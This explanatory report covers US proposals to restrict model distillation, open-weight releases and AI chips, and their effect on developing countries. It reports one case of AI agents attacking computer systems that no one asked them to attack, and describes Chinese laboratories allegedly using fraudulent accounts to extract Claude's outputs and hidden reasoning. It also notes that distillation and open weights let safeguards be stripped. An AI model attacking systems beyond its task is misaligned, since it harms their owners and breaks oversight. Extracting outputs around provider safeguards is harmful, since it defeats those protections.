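# Restricting model distillation, open-weight release and AI chips: the proposals and their effects on developing countries

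## How countries without frontier laboratories obtain AI

Governments and AI companies restrict, or want to restrict, model distillation, open-weight release and AI chips to control who can build and run advanced artificial intelligence. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Open-weight release means publishing a trained model so that anyone can download it. Chip restrictions limit who may buy, or rent time on, the processors that AI needs. Most of these measures are aimed at China, but they also affect many other countries.

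A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and a non-frontier country has no developer able to train one. Today almost every country except the United States and China is non-frontier, including nearly all developing (low- or middle-income) countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. So a hospital, start-up or ministry in a developing country such as Kenya or Indonesia has to get most of its capable AI from abroad.

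### Weights, training and compute

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the weights. The program reads an enormous amount of text, predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the program can run the model, while others must ask someone who has them to run it.

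Training and running a model both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of top-end chips for weeks or months. Running one takes far less, and the hardware needed depends largely on memory, because all the weights have to fit. Eight billion weights stored at 16 bits each fill about 16 gigabytes, which one good graphics card can hold. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a compression called quantisation that loses some accuracy, reduces this to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so it needs a server with several expensive chips.

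Developers can own AI chips or rent them. Most frontier developers rent their chips from cloud companies rather than own them, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how cloud companies commonly bill by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) and charge extra for storage and network traffic. A developer that rents 100 chips for 30 days therefore pays for 72,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

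### Where the compute is

Roughly three-quarters of the world's known AI compute is in the United States. For 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the American share of the 500 largest known clusters (groups of chips connected to work on one job) as 75%, China's as 15% and everyone else's as 10%. These figures match a snapshot that Epoch AI took in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that such data cover only 10–20% of all AI supercomputers, with especially poor coverage of Chinese companies.

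A newer estimate avoids this problem by counting chips as they cross borders. Using customs records and figures for domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The Chinese figure is less certain because smuggling is hard to detect in customs data, and Epoch AI's median estimate in April was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute.

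North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific host more than 90% of the AI capacity that leading firms are projected to have, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). Africa has a small part of the rest. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, but these include data centres of every kind, not only AI clusters. African companies and researchers have mostly relied on cloud facilities in Europe or the United States, partly because cloud companies build where electricity is reliable. Kenya's grid is fairly stable, but much of West and Central Africa has blackouts every day.

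National shares don't show whether a country has chips good enough for training, chips suited only to running models, or neither. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, calls these three groups of countries Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert. It records which Nvidia chips customers could rent in October 2023 in each of the 187 cloud regions of six large providers, three American and three Chinese. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider sells as one location. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and 30 had one with GPUs. Seventeen of the 30, with Hong Kong counted separately, offered the A100 of 2020 or its successor, the H100. The other 13 had nothing newer than the V100 of 2017. India was the only developing country besides China in the better-equipped group. Indonesia had five regions, two of them with GPUs, in both cases V100s.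 South Africa, the only African country on the list, had three regions, one of them with V100s, and Kenya had none.

The census recorded types of chip but not how many there were, and it left out private and government clusters, so a country in the Desert may still have some chips of its own. The experts whom the researchers interviewed thought that counting the chips would show a larger American lead. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that export controls could not explain why countries other than China also had mostly old chips. They suggest that new chips arrive first in the United States, where demand started. The shortage in poorer countries therefore began before many of the rules that may now worsen it.

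A later Oxford Internet Institute study, cited by Deloitte, found public AI compute in 34 countries and training-level chips in 24 of them. That would leave about ten countries with public AI compute but no training-level chips, and roughly 160 with no public AI compute. Indonesia's position may have improved since 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as operating or having announced cloud regions there.

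A country does not necessarily control the data centres within its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which gives the US government legal leverage over machines in other countries. Chinese companies operate 5%, in a narrower set of countries that includes Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and lack an identified operator for 36% of the investment value.

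### Four routes to a capable model

The easiest way to get capable AI is hosted access, which means using a model over the internet, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets a developer's own software send requests. The provider runs the model in its own data centres, sets the terms of use and keeps the weights. Providers usually charge by the amount of text sent and generated, so a start-up in Nairobi can begin with a few dollars and without buying AI hardware. Prices have fallen steeply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

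For many people, internet access is a bigger obstacle than price. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income ones. Data also has to leave the country, which some hospitals and ministries cannot allow.

The provider can cut off API access at any time by suspending an account or withdrawing from a country, and its government may be able to order it to do so. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the three largest companies selling models through an API hold over 60% of that market, so developers have few alternatives. A developer that loses access keeps its own software, its data and any answers it saved, but no longer has a model.

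Downloading an open-weight model avoids that risk. The main source is Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts more than two million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed its download records and found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Most of the other downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models.

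The weights of open-weight models are usually free. A developer using them pays for the machine that runs them and, often, for fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on the developer's own data, such as Swahili medical notes. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes large language models as expensive to build but relatively cheap to fine-tune. Where there are no GPUs, Gomes says, the practical choice is between running a small model on an ordinary server and sending the data abroad to a hosted one. Developers who run their own model therefore have full control of it, but it is often weaker than the one a hosted service would supply.

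The original developer can narrow access to open-weight models by no longer publishing them, and a government can do so by forbidding their publication or use. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds since the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Either step would cut off future models but would not delete a copy that a developer in Jakarta has already downloaded. That developer would mainly lose out later, as its copy falls behind newer models. The producer of an open-weight model has no technical means of taking it back and cannot see or stop its misuse, which is the main argument for restricting such releases.

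A developer can also train its own model. Almost no one can train a frontier model, and the cost of doing so has grown two- to threefold a year for the past nine years, according to the estimate CSIS gives. However, a university can train a small model for one language or one task with a modest number of chips. Funding figures give a sense of what governments and companies can afford. India's national AI programme has US$1.25 billion over five years, and Africa's AI start-ups together have raised US$803 million since 2019, according to ORF Middle East.

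Very few companies control the supply of chips, and whoever controls it can close this route. Nvidia in chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in production and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print the circuits each hold 80% or more of their market. The United States government uses that position by requiring sellers to get an export licence before they ship controlled items. Since 19 November 2026 sellers have needed one to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Kenya is not on that list. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An Indonesian university that wants its own cluster therefore has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, while an American cloud company building outside Jakarta does not.

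Chips that a laboratory owns keep working after its supply is cut off, but they become outdated. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 about three years later, and a laboratory that cannot buy replacements falls another generation behind with each release. A developer that rents chips loses access to them as soon as the contract ends, but keeps the weights it trained if it has copied them to its own storage.

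Finally, a developer can use distillation to transfer some of a stronger model's ability to a smaller one. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions and trains the smaller model (the student) on its answers. The answers and the compute to train the student usually cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch. Distillation depends on the other routes, because it requires some chips and a teacher, either hosted or downloaded.

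Who can stop distillation depends on whether the teacher model is hosted or downloaded. Providers of hosted models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and distillation that breaks those terms is called unauthorised distillation. Providers can block accounts they suspect, and governments can add legal penalties. With a downloaded teacher there is no account to block, and the only restriction is the licence that came with the weights. In either case, the student model's developer keeps the model and the answers it has already collected, but loses the chance to learn from the next, better teacher.

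### Which control narrows which route

Developers combine these routes. A team in Nairobi might download a Chinese model, fine-tune it on rented chips in Europe, fill gaps in its Swahili data with answers from a hosted model, and call the same hosted model directly for the hardest questions. A rule about one route can therefore disrupt the others.

All three proposed controls push developers towards hosted access, though none is meant to close it. Hosted access is also the route that leaves developers with the least if someone cuts it off.

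| Proposed control | Route it narrows | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against unauthorised distillation | Distilling from a hosted model | Hosted access, if providers check or block more customers |
| Limits on publishing open-weight models, or on using Chinese ones | Downloading and adapting a model | Distilling from a downloaded teacher |
| Export licences for chips | Training on owned chips | Running downloaded models on local servers |
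| Limits on renting out compute | Training on rented chips | So far aimed at Chinese customers; may reduce data-centre building in the countries that host them |

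## The strategic argument for controlling all three

American officials and companies began arguing about all three controls at once in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3. The model came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anyone could download it, it came from a country under US chip controls, and US officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model.

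Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had already made much of the case for control. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important. The company's fullest statement is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that compares a future in which the United States tightens its controls with one in which it does not. On 16 July the company was again asking for tighter controls because of unauthorised distillation, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

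### The dispute of July 2026

Parts of the US government had wanted to restrict Chinese models for some time. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, recounts an Axios report of 20 July on several attempts to do so. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Exports to foreign organisations on this list need a licence, which the department usually refuses. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

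On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and groups published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. The letter, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying the prices of frontier models, create competition, and keep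 customers from depending on one provider. They also defend distillation as a common development technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction from closed models. Many of the signatories have a financial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that wider use of open-weight models could raise chip sales for companies such as Nvidia.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for three other measures:

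- The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should stop smuggling and other workarounds.
- Policymakers should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass through mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

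Mandatory testing can still stop a particular release. In June, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block powerful models that independent assessors judged too risky (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*).

Amodei argues that compute largely decides who has the best models and that China cannot make enough advanced chips, so keeping American chips out of China keeps it behind. He argues that distillation lets a developer short of chips come within months of the frontier, so chip controls work only partly unless governments also act against distillation. He adds that safety tests have to come before release because no one can recall released weights. In his view, an authoritarian lead or mass misuse would do such grave harm that preventing it justifies the controls.

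### Compute largely decides who leads

This premise rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when trained with more compute and data. In *2028* Anthropic argues that most gains in capability have come from using more compute. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that produce better training methods, and companies need them to run models for customers. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the US Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute but "meaningfully lags only on compute".

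Chinese laboratories nevertheless do well with few chips. Their best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The American advantage in computing power therefore does not look decisive.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how far a chip advantage should put the US ahead. IFP reasons that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so even a very large advantage in chips gives a fairly modest lead. From past trends, it calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half as long, and IFP attributes the difference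 to distillation. Since 16 is four doublings, halving China's compute again would lengthen the lead by only about three months.

Chinese efficiency is another possible explanation. Laboratories with few chips have good reason to find methods that need fewer, and DeepSeek became famous for doing so. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and American developers can adopt Chinese methods. Anthropic adds that the gains from compute and better methods multiply, so efficiency helps the side with more chips at least as much. Compute is probably the main reason for the American lead, but the lead grows slowly even when the compute advantage grows quickly.

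### China does not have enough chips

According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Total processing performance is the measure of chip power in US export rules. Chinese manufacturers have no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Executives at Chinese laboratories complain of too little compute and blame export controls.

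Some critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that China's main industrial programmes began years before the controls. China's more recent behaviour also suggests that it would pursue its own chips with or without them. President Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, but the Chinese government has avoided it in order to develop its own sector, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The controls may still speed up China's chip development, but that would undermine Amodei's case only if Chinese factories caught up within the few years that he thinks matter most.

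Chinese laboratories also use American chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting US$2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic cites both cases and concludes that the controls work but need tightening. This claim is hard to test against the size of the gap between American and Chinese models, because Anthropic can attribute a small gap to evasion and a large one to the controls. The figures for Huawei's output are better evidence of a shortage, since they do not depend on how good Chinese models are.

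### Distillation brings Chinese developers within months of the frontier

Amodei argues that distillation saves compute and so lets Chinese laboratories build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, though it does not let China equal or overtake the United States. Anthropic therefore treats action against distillation as part of enforcing chip controls. It also expects chip controls to hinder distillation, because distillation needs some compute.

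Ryan Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions against Chinese laboratories that commit large-scale fraud, thinks many people in Washington overestimate how much distillation explains Chinese AI progress. DeepSeek's R1 model owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Moonshot developed its own method of coordinating many AI agents. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

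Amodei's argument requires only a delay, however. If distillation erases about half of the expected American lead, as IFP estimates from scarce evidence, stopping it would matter a great deal. Chinese laboratories also benefit from American AI through smuggled chips and espionage, but tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that distillation deserves particular attention because it is fixable.

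It is doubtful how far distillation can be prevented. Fedasiuk points out that anyone with access to a model's answers, including an honest customer, can turn them into training data, so a ban on the technique is unenforceable. He would punish fraud instead, and Amodei and the letter's signatories also prefer targeted measures to a general ban. They disagree more about how much of the Chinese achievement came from theft than about whether distillation should be legal.

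### No one can recall released weights

The letter's signatories concede this premise and note that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Anthropic adds that users can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

The two sides disagree about whether open-weight models are more dangerous overall. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and repair more vulnerabilities than one company can. They also point out that attackers can breach closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

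Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as a best case.

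Software may be different. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. That supports the signatories' claim that strong models help defenders. But Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, so these defenders had it before most attackers, whereas an open-weight release gives both sides access at the same time.

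Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether open models pose a higher risk. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government, because a US-only rule would restrict American open-weight models and leave Chinese ones on sale or free to download everywhere else. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

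His other demands make that cooperation harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said China would like the United States to remove export controls and Entity List designations if it wants to cooperate on AI, NDTV reported. Anthropic, however, believes the prospects for talks are best when the American lead is large. Some cooperation has taken place with export controls in force. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is still far from shared tests that could stop a release.

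### An authoritarian lead or mass misuse would be a grave harm

Amodei distinguishes two dangers, which he had described earlier in the year in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He also fears that individuals or groups will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously.

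Open weights mainly affect the risk of misuse. Amodei considers them irrelevant to Chinese military power, because the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the army. Chip controls and action against distillation are meant chiefly to preserve the American lead, and safety tests to prevent misuse.

Anthropic fears AI-enabled repression because authoritarian rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and AI could do much of that work. The company also cites the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

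It is harder to show that a better model would lead to military domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained units as well as AI, and China may be ahead in some of these even if American models are better. Bauschard agrees that democracies need strong AI, but warns that Chinese leaders facing an overwhelming American lead might act against Taiwan while they thought they still could.

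Anthropic replies that a government can put new AI capabilities into the field within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. This reply is strong for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software and an opponent may need months to repair its systems. It is weaker for drones, which have to be manufactured. A lead of some months therefore gives a greater advantage in cyber operations than in conventional war, though the advantage in cyber operations depends on how fast the other side can patch.

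### The charge of protectionism

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that the company had reached a valuation of US$965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics also questioned Anthropic's standing to complain about distillation, because it had paid US$1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

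Amodei answered that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

That is a good answer about a ban, which would remove cheap models from law-abiding firms and leave them available to everyone else, but it does not cover the measures Amodei supports. Chip controls and less distillation would also weaken companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic says openly in *2028* that it wants American AI to win foreign markets before Chinese AI does. A commercial motive does not make the premises false, and Nvidia has an equally strong motive for rejecting them. Neither company's confidence is good evidence of how well the controls would work.

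### The later argument: a lead buys time for safety

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the controls another purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. It proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

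If democracies slow down alone by more than the length of the American lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and asks for the controls he had supported in July. He also asked the government to act against Chinese companies' remote access to data centres outside China. *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a passage in which he expected such measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

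President Trump rejected the warnings about risk but supported the aim of staying ahead, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026). Still, the administration has held back from harsher measures. China could respond to them by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

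Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls how long a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She concludes that most of them simply want a larger lead, in which case they can always cite the need to get ahead first as a reason not to slow down yet.

Estimates of the achievable lead are also modest. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead is now six to seven months and would be 13 to 14, near the low end of Anthropic's range, if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work so closely. If IFP's relation between compute and time held at larger ratios, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of about 170 to 1, roughly ten times today's.

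ChinaTalk is nevertheless fairly optimistic about slowing down, because Chinese laboratories would then have fewer new American models to learn from. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project do not share this optimism. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. On that view, the controls can gain some time but cannot replace an agreement with China.

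Amodei (2026) still supports export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants the United States to seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give independent evaluators access to AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

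### Developing countries in the argument

These premises concern the United States, China and people who might misuse a model, and none mentions developing countries. *2028* mentions the Global South only as cheaper markets where Huawei and Alibaba may sell data centres and models if the United States fails to act. The open letter discusses American factories, hospitals and farms. Its points about cost and control would apply at least as well in Kenya or Indonesia, but it does not make that case.

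The strategic argument does not establish how the controls would affect a university in Nairobi. Any loss of access there would be a side effect, as would any benefit, such as protection from an engineered virus that would cross borders. Evidence that the controls slow Chinese laboratories cannot show how large either effect would be.

The controls can affect other countries because Chinese companies use American chips remotely in data centres outside China. Ending that access would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, particularly in South-East Asia, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Rivalry between America and China can also bring other countries offers from both. When Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, American officials hurried to prepare a competing proposal.

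## Distillation: how it works and how much it contributes

Distillation plays a large role in Amodei's case for the controls because he thinks it brings laboratories with few chips within months of the frontier. Whether he is right depends on what a student model can learn from a teacher's outputs, and on how much of a modern model's ability comes from such learning.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

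A language model works one token, or fragment of text, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. Teacher and student process the same text, and at each position the training program measures how far apart their probabilities are. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average difference, which researchers call the loss:

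L = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · ln [ pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ]

N is the number of positions in the text. The teacher's probability for token v at position t is pₜ(v), and the student's is qₜ(v). The inner sum, over the whole vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a medical note reads "fever and a", and for the next word the teacher gives "cough" 80%, "headache" 15% and "rash" 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20), or about 0.20. Training moves the student towards "cough" and also teaches it that "headache" is three times as likely as "rash", which it could not learn from the word "cough" alone. Hinton and his colleagues flattened both sets of probabilities during training so that the unlikely tokens counted for more.

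Researchers still use this loss. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's input includes some of the marking criteria for a question and a good answer to it, while the student's input is only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Distillation in the technical sense trains a student model to match the teacher's probabilities, which hosted models do not provide in full. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, therefore writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that this form of distillation is impossible through an API. A developer who has the teacher's weights can still use it, so a university in Nairobi can match the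 probabilities of an open-weight model it has downloaded, but not those of Claude.

### Training on the teacher's text

The form of distillation now in dispute uses only the teacher's text output. The developer saves the teacher's responses, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. The loss becomes –(1/N) Σₜ ln qₜ(yₜ), where yₜ is the token the teacher generated.

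Each token the teacher writes is one draw from its probabilities, so over very many replies the second loss pushes the student in the same direction as the first. But a single draw carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so training on text needs many more examples. In the medical example, the teacher would write "rash" in one reply in 20, and that reply would briefly push the student the wrong way.

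The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide or summarise these steps, partly to make distillation harder. Anthropic says that several Chinese laboratories got Claude to write out its reasoning anyway. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, who has analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers that use distillation, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Military Times, 2026).

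Developers also use a stronger model to grade the student's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) counts this as distillation, although the student never trains on the teacher's text. Such a broad definition makes it hard to say which models are distilled. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to create data for a small program that converts PDFs to clean text, then trains a new model on that text. It is unclear whether the new model is distilled from GPT.

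Distillation is common by any of these definitions. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert says that the Olmo models and Nvidia's Nemotron models were both trained using other developers' models, which in Nemotron's case included Chinese open-weight models.

### Which abilities pass to the student

Distillation works well for short tasks with a clear method. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on reasoning traces from small or mid-sized commercial versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it only to 3.4%. The starting score was so low that some of the gain probably came from the model learning to set out a solution at all.

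The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training that included reasoning raised accuracy from 1% to between 12% and 16%, while training on questions and answers alone raised it to 11%. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than full traces but more than answers alone, so hiding the reasoning reduces the benefit of distillation but doesn't eliminate it.

A student's size also limits what it can learn. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a teacher that calls a small model between 3 and 85 times per problem and combines the results. The teacher generally improved with more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear trend and stayed below it. Cleaner data, longer training and adjusting more of the student's weights did not close the gap, but a student with 4 billion weights outperformed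 the teacher. A developer without the chips for a larger student therefore will not surpass the teacher by collecting better answers.

Distillation is poor at transferring the ability to do long tasks, such as repairing a large program over several hours. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes this to the limits of imitation. A student that copies successful demonstrations sees little of how to recover from its own mistakes, so they accumulate, whereas a teacher trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering. A student that got each step right 99% of the time and could not recover would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The student can still come close to its teacher on benchmarks, which mostly consist of shorter tasks, so benchmark scores may overstate how close it is in use.

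Training on a large number of answers does not always help. Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs made the student worse, and says the best teacher is often not the strongest model. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data. A small set of answers can be enough for a narrow purpose. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. They warned that a laboratory relying too much on distillation would come to depend on other developers' breakthroughs.

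Distillation does not reliably pass on a model's safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude's protections against misuse are lost when another laboratory distils it, and that student models can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. It bases the second claim on its own research but gives no figures for it.

### The alleged campaigns

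Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and said the prompts focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning.

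In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On 10 September, Anthropic published much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), totalling about 190 million exchanges, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 200 million".

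| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
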